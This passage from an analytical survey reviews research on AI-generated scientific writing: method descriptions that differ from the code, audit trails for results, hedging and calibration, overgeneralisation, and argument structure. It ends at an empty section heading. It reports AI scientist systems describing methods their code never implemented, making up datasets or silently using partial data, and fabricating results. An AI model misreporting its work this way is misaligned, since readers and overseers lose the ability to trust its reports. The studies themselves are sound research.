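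Descriptions of method can likewise differ from what was done. *Beyond the Text* (2026) found at least one inconsistency in 28 of 96 collections of code and documents produced by research agents. The most common kind was a substantial difference between the description and the code. In an example from *ScientistOne* (2026), a paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with a search guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing rule that never called a language model.

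*ScientistOne* also suggests a possible cause of the mismatches between method and code. The lowest agreement, in 3 of 15 papers, came from ARC, a system that wrote the code and the paper in separate stages with no shared representation of the work. A model writing a methods section under those conditions has to rely more on what such sections usually contain. The systems compared also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that the separation caused the mismatches.

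### Records that tie a number to a run

A system can avoid much of this by keeping the model from retyping results. A program runs the experiment and saves each result to a file under a descriptive label. Another program inserts these values into the paper, and a final check compares the finished text with the files. Running code is not enough by itself, since the agents that Lee and colleagues tested ran code and most of their papers still failed.

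*Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) describes a system that included such a final check. In the single project described, a script used the saved results to reproduce all 77 quantitative claims in a report on spatial statistics, and another check looked for outdated numbers from earlier runs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, audited three tasks with a system that links each claim to its sources, code and experiments. Depending on the task and the type of link, 3.6–16.7% of claims still had an unresolved mismatch. The three comparison systems did worse every time, but the developers of the winning system ran the audit.

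A reader who has only the paper can rarely tell whether its numbers came from the experiments it describes. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* cites an audit by Luo and colleagues in which half the papers had hidden methodological failures. Judgments based on the manuscript alone were 53.7% accurate, barely better than guessing, compared with 81.5% when files from the research process were included. AI reviewers have the same difficulty. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that a reviewer without the data couldn't tell even if every ablation result (the system's performance with one part removed) were invented.

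The most useful record is the code, settings, log and result files, with a link from each reported number to the run that produced it. The program has to write the results itself, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues didn't count an agent's notes or the text of its paper as evidence. Their checker compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files, and it was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. Most of the numbers it couldn't certify were also traceable, so a missing link is a reason to look further, not proof that a number was invented.

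Studies differ on what to call a result with no record. *RIDAR* (2026), a system for auditing research agents, classifies as fabrication any description of work that left no execution record. Alfaqeeh and colleagues are more cautious, because an agent may have calculated a value without saving it. Their caution seems right for single numbers but less convincing for a whole experiment, which would normally leave some files.

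Even a complete record doesn't show that the data were real. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that two AI scientist systems occasionally made up their own datasets, or used only part of the data they were given, without mentioning it in the paper. It recommends that journals require the logs and code from the whole research process, which would reveal made-up data if the system generated them with a program. For a study like the insomnia trial, the computer record begins only when somebody enters the answers, so a reader would also need the completed questionnaires or some other evidence that the 40 people took part.

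## Hedging as a habit of genre and as a report of uncertainty

Researchers who have done a real study still have to decide how firmly to state their findings. In the sample paragraph about lakes, the burial rate "suggests" that sediments "may" offset part of the carbon from peat. Both words are hedges, which weaken a writer's commitment to a claim. Boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", strengthen it. A hedge should express a degree of doubt, but writers also hedge for reasons that have little to do with doubt, and a language model learns all these uses from the same texts.

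### What hedges do in academic prose

The linguist Ken Hyland, who has studied research articles since the 1990s, describes several functions of hedges. Some make a claim more precise, as when a biologist writes that a species "usually" nests in trees. Some protect the writer, since "the data suggest" is a weaker commitment to a conclusion that may turn out to be wrong. Others show deference to readers, who have to accept a claim before it counts as knowledge and may resent being told what to think. "We believe" and "one possible explanation" leave them room to disagree. A single "may" can serve all these functions at once, so even the person who wrote it might struggle to say how much it expresses doubt.

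Boosters are partly social too. "Of course" invites readers to treat a claim as something that everybody in the field already accepts.

How often writers hedge therefore depends on their discipline as well as their evidence. Hyland found more hedges in philosophy, sociology and applied linguistics than in physics and engineering. Philosophers may well have more to doubt, but they also write for readers who expect them to allow for objections. Customs also change over time. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) cites work by Yao, Wei and Wang showing that expressions of uncertainty declined over 25 years of articles in *Science*. It seems unlikely that the decline came only from scientists becoming surer of their results.

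The frequency argument applies to hedges much as it does to references. A model can learn from thousands of articles how often sociologists write "may" when they interpret a result. It is less able to learn how much a particular sociologist doubted a particular result, because that is a single fact and the text often doesn't reveal it.

### When a hedge carries information

A hedge reports uncertainty only if it varies with the chance that the answer is right. One way to test this is to check 100 of a model's hedged answers and 100 of its plain ones, and see whether the hedged answers are wrong more often.

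| | Hedged answers correct | Plain answers correct | Share of all errors found among the hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 of 100 | 72 of 100 | 30 of 58 (52%) |
| Model B | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 60 of 70 (86%) |

Model A is right 71% of the time overall and 70% of the time when it hedges, so a reader gains little by noticing its hedges. With samples of this size, the two-point gap between its hedged and unhedged answers could easily be chance. Model B is right 65% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time when it hedges and 90% when it doesn't. A reader with time to check only half the answers can find most of Model B's errors by checking the hedged ones. With Model A, this strategy works about as well as picking answers at random.

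Both models hedge exactly half their answers and could use the same words, so a reader can't tell which kind of model wrote a text from the number of hedges or how judicious they seem.

The table compares hedges with correctness, but hedges can also be compared with how strongly the model favours an answer. If a model learned the same wrong publication year for a paper from thousands of bibliographies, it will favour that year strongly, and stating the year without a hedge would accurately reflect the model's state even though the year is wrong. Researchers call it factual calibration when hedges match correctness, and faithful calibration when they match how strongly the model favours its answer.

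### Measuring intrinsic confidence

Intrinsic confidence is how strongly a model favours one answer. Token probabilities give one estimate, but the probability of any single wording is too low when the model can word the same answer in many ways, because the total is split among them. Researchers can also look for signals in the model's internal activations. Most studies of hedging use a simpler method: they ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the model gives the same answer.

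Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, sampled 20 more answers to each question. Another model checked whether each new answer contradicted the original, and the confidence was

$$\text{conf} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of contradicting answers}}{20}.$$

If a model dates a paper to 2016 and 8 of 20 further answers give a different year, its confidence in 2016 is 0.6. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai without hedging any of them. The same test on those three answers would put its confidence in each date at zero, because the other two contradict it.

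Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, adapted the method to longer answers by checking each claim separately. A sample that neither supports nor contradicts the claim counts as half a contradiction. They left other measures of confidence out of the main experiments because those measures agreed poorly with the models' wording in early trials. If anything, this choice should make the models look better at matching their wording to their confidence.

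Resampling measures how consistent a model's answers are under particular settings. At temperature 0 the answers should all be the same, so the method would assign full confidence to every one. The studies of hedging therefore draw the extra answers with some randomness.

### Scoring the match between words and confidence

Researchers need to give a hedge a number before they can compare it with a confidence of 0.6. Yona and colleagues define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability a reader would assign to it from the wording alone. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) lists medians from a survey of how people read such phrases: 0.95 for "almost certain", 0.70 for "likely" and "probably", 0.50 for "about even" and 0.20 for "unlikely".

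For an answer with one claim, the faithfulness score is then

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|.$$

When a model's confidence is 0.6, a plain answer (decisiveness 1) scores 0.6 and an answer hedged with "probably" scores 0.9. Unnecessary hedges lower the score as much as missing ones do. To compare models, the researchers average each model's scores across confidence levels from 0 to 1, weighting every level equally. A model that always answers plainly gets 0.5.

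Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, none of the models expressed any uncertainty, and all scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Most scores barely changed when the prompt asked for hedges where appropriate, and the highest was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about lesser-known people and works. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered Gemini Ultra's score to 0.53.

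Liu and colleagues repeated this with 16 models and 10 sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best prompt for each set.

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that has nothing to do with confidence. This is right for a model that never hedges, but the formula is kinder to one that always does. A model that attached "probably" to every single answer would score

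$$1 - \int_0^1 |0.7 - c|\,dc = 1 - \frac{0.7^2 + 0.3^2}{2} = 0.71,$$

and one that called everything "about even" would score 0.75. Without tracking anything, both would beat the best score that Yona and colleagues found and every model's average in the later study. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 may therefore mean only that the prompt made the model hedge more.

The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is better evidence of whether hedges report uncertainty, since a model that always hedges can't produce one. Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation even for the best combinations of model and prompt, because the models hedged some confident answers and stated some uncertain ones plainly. Liu and colleagues compared average decisiveness with average confidence across their sets of questions and found a statistically significant correlation for only 2 of the 16 models. One was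 a base model, Llama 3.1 8B (0.65), and the other was a version of Tulu 3 8B whose post-training stopped after it was trained on example answers (0.40). Raters' preference for confident answers might explain why the fully trained models did worse, but two models are too few to establish that.

### Whether a model has its own code

These scores depend on the assumption that a model uses "perhaps" the way people do. A model could instead use "perhaps" consistently when its confidence is high, and a reader who learned this pattern could still use the word to judge the model's confidence. Liu and Cohan tested for this in May 2026 with 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several sizes of Qwen3, on 11 sets of questions.

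Liu and Cohan prompted the models to answer briefly and to convey their uncertainty by "precisely hedging", with at most one hedge per sentence. They used another model to pick out the hedges. For each hedge, they averaged the answering model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences that contained it. If "likely" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its average is 0.7. They kept only hedges that occurred at least ten times and treated the absence of a hedge as one more item in the vocabulary.

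The averages were fairly stable within one set of questions. Liu and Cohan estimated the averages on one batch of questions and used them to predict the confidence of sentences in another. When both batches came from the same set, the typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. The error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 when the second batch came from a different set.

The averages for Qwen3-32B show how much the subject matters:

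| Hedge | Lesser-known people and works (PopQA) | Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | Science exam questions (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

"Possibly" in a science answer came with higher confidence than "probably" in an answer about an obscure novel. A reader would learn more about the model's confidence from the subject than from the hedge. But the words aren't interchangeable, since "possibly" was far below "probably" in the middle column, where the model judged whether an answer contained a hallucination.

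Most models used their hedges less distinctively than that column suggests. Liu and Cohan measured the spread of the averages within each set of questions as the standard deviation divided by the mean. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 (their text gives 0.17 to 0.29, but the two newest Gemini models were at 0.08). They reject the explanation that the models were confident throughout, because confidence usually ranged from 0 to 1 within a task. But a range doesn't show how often low values occurred, and if they were rare, the averages would be close together even for a model that hedged well.

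The order of the hedges looks more consistent across sets of questions, largely because of the difference between hedging and not hedging. The average rank correlation between sets, which measures how well hedges such as "probably" and "might" keep the same order, was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5, from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. It rose slightly for two of the smaller or older models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B.

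The presence of a hedge often carries some information about a model's confidence, but the choice between "likely" and "possibly" usually carries much less. Larger models within a family were more consistent across subjects, but their hedges differed less from one another.

Some of the examples raise doubts about the measurements. GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans "are often more hostile" to algae, and the study counted "often" as a marker of uncertainty. In Hyland's terms, the word adds precision, because it indicates how frequently something happens and not how sure the writer is. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that a particular person was born in Belgrade, and the measured confidence was 1.00. The check compared whole sentences with the new samples, so if the model expressed the same doubt every time, the doubt itself may have counted as agreement.

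The study tested only answers of one to three sentences, with extended reasoning turned off or at its minimum. The models also had explicit instructions to hedge precisely, so the results don't describe how they hedge without such instructions.

### Performed hesitancy

Essays leave more room for another kind of hedging. A writer can call a question "deeply nuanced" without saying what makes it hard, or write that the answer "depends on how one defines causation" without giving a definition. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) calls this performed hesitancy and contrasts it with genuine markers, which express a degree of likelihood ("probably", "may") or name the evidence behind a claim ("judging by the biopsy results").

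Bakhshi compared 225 argumentative texts: 75 by human experts, 75 by human non-experts and 75 by four language models. The human texts came from magazines, think tanks and blogs, and all predated ChatGPT. Another language model marked up every sentence.

| | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed markers per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
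| Texts that end on an open question | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

The models produced one performed marker in about every nine sentences, compared with one in 17 for people. They also used more genuine markers than the non-experts did. The models' texts had about two genuine markers for each performed one, compared with five in the experts' texts.

The prompt complicates the comparison because the models were told to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human authors were not. Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced performed hesitancy, so that ordinary model output would contain more. The instruction seems at least as likely to have increased it, since a model writing about free will can easily comply by remarking how complex the subject is. It could also explain why so many of the models' essays ended on an open question. Bakhshi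 didn't test a prompt without the instruction.

Nobody checked the labels systematically against human judgments either. The categories depend on wording alone, so the "may" in the sample paragraph about lakes would count as genuine, although the lakes were invented and nobody was uncertain about them. "It depends on how one defines causation" would count as performed, although it is sometimes the most useful thing a philosopher can say. The study is therefore evidence that models overuse certain cautious phrases, at least under this prompt. A test like Liu and Cohan's is needed to find out whether a model's "probably" reports any uncertainty.

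### Lost qualifications

Models also make the opposite mistake and leave out necessary qualifications, which they can do without removing any hedge words. For example, if a summary of the lake study said that northern lakes bury 41 grams of carbon per square metre per year, it would omit that the figure came from twelve lakes.

Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee studied such losses in a 2025 paper in *Royal Society Open Science*, comparing 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. A summary overgeneralised if its claim was broader than the original's, for instance if it turned "the treatment was effective in this group" into "the treatment is effective". Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

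The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. The ratio of frequencies would be smaller. If people overgeneralised in 20% of summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 55%.

Overstatement has also increased in papers that people submit under their own names. Qiu and colleagues measured the rhetorical strength of 8,485 abstracts submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. They counted an abstract as strong if it stressed novelty, impact and wide applicability, and weak if it stressed limits and uncertainties. Better results justify stronger claims, so the researchers needed to separate the style from the results.

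They did this by having a language model write 30 new abstracts for each paper from its methods and results alone. Each one imitated a different persona, such as a sleep-deprived PhD student or a well-known scientist. GPT-4o then compared the original with each of the 30 and chose the one with the stronger claims. A statistical model turned these choices into scores, assuming that an abstract of strength $a$ beats one of strength $b$ with probability

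$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

An abstract three times as strong as another should win 75% of the time. In a sample of comparisons, the majority vote of people with computer science degrees matched GPT-4o's choice 88% of the time.

Average strength fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. Qiu and colleagues divided 2,000 abstracts from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by strength and estimated how much of the text in each group came from language models. The estimate was 20.9% for the strongest group and 9.0% for the weakest. They conclude that writing assistance largely drives the rise.

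They checked whether the estimator mistakes bold writing for AI writing. In abstracts from 2017 to 2023, the estimator detected almost no AI text in any group, however bold. But the main result is a correlation across ten groups. Researchers in applied subfields such as computer vision write in a stronger style than those in theoretical ones, and if they also use AI more, the same pattern would appear. Ambitious researchers may also adopt new tools sooner. Comparing drafts before and after people edited them with a model would provide stronger evidence than another correlation.

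More strongly worded abstracts didn't get better review scores, but they were cited more. On a strength scale from roughly −5 to 5, each extra point was associated with about 24 more citations, after controlling for review scores, subfield and year. Authors therefore have some reason to keep a model's bolder wording.

These results don't contradict Bakhshi's. A remark that the subject is complex is easy to write, and a model can add one to a text after dropping the limits that the evidence imposed.

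### Making hedges match confidence

Since resampling gives a usable estimate of confidence, developers can train a model to put that estimate into words. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, take a model's own sampled answers, add hedges to reflect how much the samples vary, and fine-tune the model on the result. They aim to change how firmly the model states its answers without changing the answers themselves, so it should be wrong as often as before but give more warning. They tested the method on factual questions, and it also worked with different sets of hedges and with numerical confidence.

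Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to do this in whole paragraphs, in two stages:

1. The base model writes many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model summarises them in one paragraph and attaches a confidence to each claim according to how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% name another, the summary should say so. The base model then trains on these summaries.
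2. Reinforcement learning rewards paragraphs that help a reader. A stand-in for the reader sees the paragraph, gets a related question and gives a probability to each possible answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one.

The first stage ties the hedges to the model's intrinsic confidence, and the second ties them to being right. The logarithm matters because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model's preferred one is right 60% of the time. If the paragraph leads the reader to a probability of 60%, the average reward is

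$$0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4 = -0.67.$$

If it leads the reader to 90%, the average falls to −0.98, because the large penalties outweigh the small gains. The average is highest at 60%.

Band and colleagues report that the resulting model was much better calibrated than versions of the same model trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. It was trained on a single set of general questions, but its calibration also improved on scientific and biomedical questions and in writing biographies. This improvement across subjects is encouraging because the hedges in Liu and Cohan's study shifted from one subject to another. However, Band and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and large current models may respond differently.

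Prompting takes fewer resources than training. Liu and colleagues had one model write instructions for another to reflect on its confidence and express it naturally. They report improvements in faithfulness of up to 61% across 14 models and 10 sets of questions, and human judges preferred the new answers in 83% of comparisons. Some of the improvement could come from more hedging overall, since constant hedging can itself raise the faithfulness score.

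Liu and Cohan found a sign of this when they tried a similar prompt on four models. The hedges became less distinct in all four, and for Llama 3.1 8B the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. They describe the prompt as bringing hedging closer to what human readers expect, but it evidently did not lead the models to use different words for different degrees of confidence.

Calibrating a model for accuracy doesn't automatically make its hedges faithful either. Liu and colleagues combined a hedging prompt with three existing calibration methods. Temperature scaling had mixed effects, and the other two methods cut GPT-4o mini's score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. Both scores are below 0.25, the minimum for answers with one claim if every level of confidence occurs, because even the worst possible wording differs from the confidence by only 0.75 on average. One of the two methods also mainly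 changes how confidence is calculated. Some of the drop may therefore come from the scoring rather than from worse wording.

All of these methods deal mainly with doubt about what the model can recall, such as who wrote a novel or which band played a song. The doubt in a research article is usually about what the evidence supports. Data from twelve lakes are weak evidence about lakes in general, however well the author remembers them. If a model wrote that sediments "may offset" some of the carbon in all 20 sampled responses, resampling would give the hedged sentence a confidence of 1. Testing that kind of hedge would require changing the evidence in the prompt, say from twelve lakes to twelve hundred, and checking whether the model replaces "may" with firmer wording.

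## The structure of an argument and whether it holds

How firmly a writer should state a conclusion depends on the argument that leads to it. Arguments have conventional forms too, as this made-up opening of a research article shows:

> Shallow lakes are an important part of the northern carbon cycle. Harwell and Messina (2016) found that they bury 41 grams of carbon per square metre per year, while the surrounding peat releases 30. No study has yet compared the two. We show that the lakes bury more carbon than the peat releases.

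The conclusion doesn't follow from the figures, though the sentences come in a familiar order, because both rates are per square metre and the passage gives no areas. In a region with 10 square kilometres of lakes and 50 of peat, the lakes would bury 410 tonnes of carbon a year and the peat would release 1,500.

### Moves, roles and inference

The linguist John Swales described the usual order of a research introduction in 1990. In his model, called Create a Research Space (CARS), the author establishes a territory, then a niche within it, and then occupies the niche with the new study. Each of these moves consists of smaller steps. Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026), in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, use a version with ten steps:

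| Move | Steps |
|---|---|
| Establishing a territory | Claiming that the topic is important; generalising about it; reviewing previous research |
| Establishing a niche | Continuing a tradition; indicating a gap; raising a question |
| Occupying the niche | Announcing the present research; announcing the findings; outlining the purpose; describing the structure of the article |

The passage about lakes makes all three moves in order.

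In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a different kind of analysis, based on each statement's function in an argument. The claim is what the author wants the reader to accept, the grounds are the facts behind it, and the warrant is the general rule that connects the two. In the passage, the claim is that the lakes bury more carbon than the peat releases, and the grounds are the two rates. The unstated warrant would have to be something like "the surface with the higher rate has the larger total", which holds for these rates only if the lakes cover at least 73% as much ground as the peat. If the author stated this rule, the conclusion would follow, but a reader with a map could see that the rule was false.

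A model could learn to put the moves of an argument in order and give grounds for a claim, and still draw conclusions that don't follow. Most studies of arguments written by models measure only the order of the moves or the roles of the statements, such as claim or grounds.

### Research introductions by people and by models

Sadallah and colleagues compared the introductions of 76 published applied linguistics articles with 608 that four models wrote for the same articles. Each model received the article's title and content, along with details of the works cited in the original introduction. It wrote one introduction from a basic prompt and another from a prompt that also defined Swales's moves and steps. GPT-5.5 then divided all the introductions into segments and labelled each segment with a step.

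| Share of segments (basic prompt) | People | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 59.5% | 70.1% | 57.5% | 60.6% | 54.4% |
| Niche | 16.0% | 14.6% | 19.9% | 21.1% | 22.3% |
| Occupying the niche | 24.5% | 15.3% | 22.6% | 18.3% | 23.2% |

The choice of steps distinguishes the models from people more clearly than these shares do, since GPT-5.5 and Qwen differ from people in opposite directions on the shares. People left out a whole move in 28% of their introductions and used 5.3 of the ten steps on average, while the models averaged between 6.1 and 7.4. About a third of the human introductions began by reviewing the literature, compared with at most 12% of the models' introductions. Some people began with the purpose of their study, but none of the 608 generated introductions opened with any step from the third move.

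The models' introductions also repeated the same sequences of steps more often. The most common three-step sequence in the human texts (reviewing research, generalising, then reviewing more research) appeared in 25% of them. GPT-5.5's most common sequence (claiming importance, generalising, then reviewing research) appeared in 57% of its introductions. Part of this gap comes from length, because GPT-5.5's introductions had about 14 segments and the human ones about 9, so any sequence had more places to occur. By a rough calculation, the human sequence would appear in about 37% of introductions if they had as many segments as GPT-5.5's. The same adjustment accounts for nearly all of the difference between the human texts and the basic versions by Claude and Qwen, whose most common sequences appeared in 33% and 36%.

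A measure that allows for length gives better evidence. Sadallah and colleagues counted how many steps one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one introduction's sequence into another's. They divided that count by the length of the longer sequence and subtracted the result from 1. For example, an introduction with four steps scores 0.75 against one that omits the first step and is otherwise the same. The human introductions had an average similarity of 0.33 to each other, while the averages for the sets of generated introductions ranged from 0.37 to 0.46.

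Giving the models the definitions made them more rigid. The prompt explained that moves could recur and appear in any order, but GPT-5.5's favourite sequence rose to 61%, and the number of distinct move sequences fell for every model:

| Distinct move sequences in 76 introductions | Basic prompt | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 | 8 |
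| Qwen3.5-27B | 35 | 25 |

The human introductions had 36, so Qwen with the basic prompt was almost as varied as people by this measure. Sadallah and colleagues suggest that the models followed the order in which the prompt listed the moves. The models may also have treated the definitions as a checklist, which would explain why they used more steps. Knowing the scheme doesn't seem to affect people this way. Four of the articles were by authors who discussed Swales's model or similar analyses in their own work, and none of the four followed the standard order.

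The labels are a weak point. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts about the move in 90% of sentences, nearly as often as trained students did, but about the step in only 69%, compared with 75% for the students. It was particularly poor at recognising claims of importance, the step that begins the sequence it uses most in its own writing. Sadallah and colleagues argue that using one annotator for all the texts removes the annotator as a source of bias. This is true only if GPT-5.5 makes the same mistakes on human prose as on its own.

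A blind test with a human reader supports the main finding. A student who had read the CARS guidelines and a summary of the models' habits judged which of 120 introductions Claude had written. Half were Claude's, and the student was right about 108 of the 120. The student recognised all 30 that Claude had written with the definitions and 24 of the 30 it had written without them. Since the student knew what to look for, this doesn't show that an ordinary reader would notice the difference.

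### Claims that no study exists

The claim that there is a research gap is the hardest of these steps to get right, because one overlooked study makes it false. A true claim also becomes false once somebody does the study, but the old articles that made it remain in the training data. A model therefore learns from next-token training how to write "no study has examined" far better than it learns when the sentence is still true.

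Of the 76 human introductions, 32 had no explicit gap. Where an original lacked a gap, a niche or a claim of importance, 86–96% of the generated versions added it. The models had the paper and an average of 14 cited works, with abstracts for about 72% of them. That is enough to describe the paper's work, but not to establish that nobody else had done it. Some of the added gaps may have come from elsewhere in the papers, and others may happen to be true. The study labelled the gaps but didn't check them against the literature.

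People also wrongly claim that no one has published a result. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As *AI and Math State of the Art* explains, GPT-5 had actually found ten existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". But Bloom had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of a solution, so the search also refuted ten claims that no solution had been published. A model with good search tools can evidently check whether a gap in the literature is real before writing about it, if asked.

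### Support and proposals in essays

Models also follow a fairly fixed order in opinion essays. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by five models with 1,039 short responses to 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 longer responses from *Boston Review*. A language model labelled the role of each paragraph, such as thesis, support, concession or proposal.

| What follows a paragraph of support | People (*Times*) | Models (*Times*) | People (*Boston Review*) | Models (*Boston Review*) |
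|---|---|---|---|---|
| More support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| A proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |

The models tended to open with a thesis, give some support and move on to a proposal, while people more often kept developing the support. The models' order changed little when the prompt asked for varied essays or supplied a human writer's position, biography and tone. Paragraph length could explain some of the difference in the table, because a writer who spreads the same evidence over more paragraphs will have more transitions from one supporting paragraph to another.

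Among *Times* essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the supporting points by people were unique, compared with 9.1% of those by models. People often gave a specific case, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy. Models more often appealed to unnamed research or an abstract principle. Such an essay has what Toulmin calls grounds, but they are too vague for a reader to check. The human variety comes partly from the format, though, because editors who invite several people to a debate usually look for different views.

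Kim and colleagues also had several automatic evaluators choose between human and model essays that made the same main argument. A language model that scored argument quality on 15 dimensions favoured the models' essays in 96.2% of debates. A system trained on preferences in creative writing favoured them in 50.7%, or about half. We can't tell from these results whose conclusions follow from their grounds. The study measured the diversity of arguments, not their quality, and Sadallah and colleagues acknowledge that CARS doesn't deal with claims, evidence and warrants.

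### Invalid examples in prompts

Researchers tested the role of inference more directly in 2022 and 2023 by making the inferences invalid while keeping the form of the argument. They used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model writes out its own steps before answering.

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) gives a valid and an invalid solution to a problem in which Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one finds that the sister had 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer. The researchers gave text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, 800 school mathematics problems with different kinds of examples in the prompt.

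| Worked steps in the examples | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| Valid | 48.5% |
| Invalid | 39.5% |
| In scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

The paper describes this as retaining over 80% of the performance. As a share of the improvement over no steps, it is 73%. Wang and colleagues also see no strong connection between the validity of the examples and the quality of the answers, but this claim seems overstated. Of the 196 problems where valid and invalid examples led to different outcomes, the valid ones did better on 134.

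Even after examples with invalid reasoning, the model's own steps were almost always valid when its final answer was right. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had acquired much of its reasoning ability in pretraining, and that the examples mainly served as a cue to write relevant steps in order. The experiment shows that a model can follow the format of a demonstration without copying its faulty logic, so it isn't evidence that the model was unable to reason.

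Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, extended the test to 23 harder tasks. One of their invalid examples reduced "not not True" to "not True", on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. Average accuracy was about the same with invalid examples as with valid ones, and higher than with no reasoning steps. They could afford to test only one model, Codex, and the results varied greatly from task to task.

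They also found errors in at least three of the supposedly valid prompts from earlier research. One gave 123 as the product of −61 and −3. The answer was right, but the first number should have been −41. The people who wrote and published these examples had missed the errors too.

These models are long out of date, and worked examples can make more recent reasoning models worse. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a case where the example and the new problem both used the digits 1 to 8. The example split the digits into two groups that each added up to about 18. The model applied this rule to a question about divisibility by 22 and concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18. That is correct if the number uses each digit once, but it follows from the test for divisibility by 11 rather than from the example's rule. Someone who checked only the conclusion would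 have accepted the argument.

### Structure and content in training examples

Examples can also shape a model through training. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions to mathematics problems. Another model had written these solutions, with plenty of checking and backtracking. The researchers damaged the solutions in different ways and measured average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

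| Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Two-thirds of steps deleted | 53.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has minimal impact. Training on correct solutions raised the model's score by 9.6 points, to 66.3%. Training on solutions with wrong answers raised it only to 63.1%, a small drop in the score but a loss of a third of the gain. Replacing 70% of the digits removed 45% of the gain. When every digit was random, the model presumably learned to write random digits, which ruins any calculation.

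In a shuffled solution, a correction may come before the mistake it corrects. Shuffling breaks the connections between steps as well as their order, so the results for shuffled steps also don't mean that the model needs only the appearance of an argument. In the study, phrases that suggest careful reasoning, such as "wait", were neither necessary nor sufficient for better answers. A model trained on solutions without them kept most of the improvement. After training on solutions with two-thirds of the steps missing, the model used such phrases 45 times as often as before but did slightly worse than with no training.

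Training taught the model a procedure for using skills it already had. The original model already got 84.8% on the easiest of the four tests, so it didn't need to learn arithmetic or algebra. A form like this procedure is useful for finding an answer, while the conventional order of an introduction mainly helps the reader.

### Reasoning that works back from the answer

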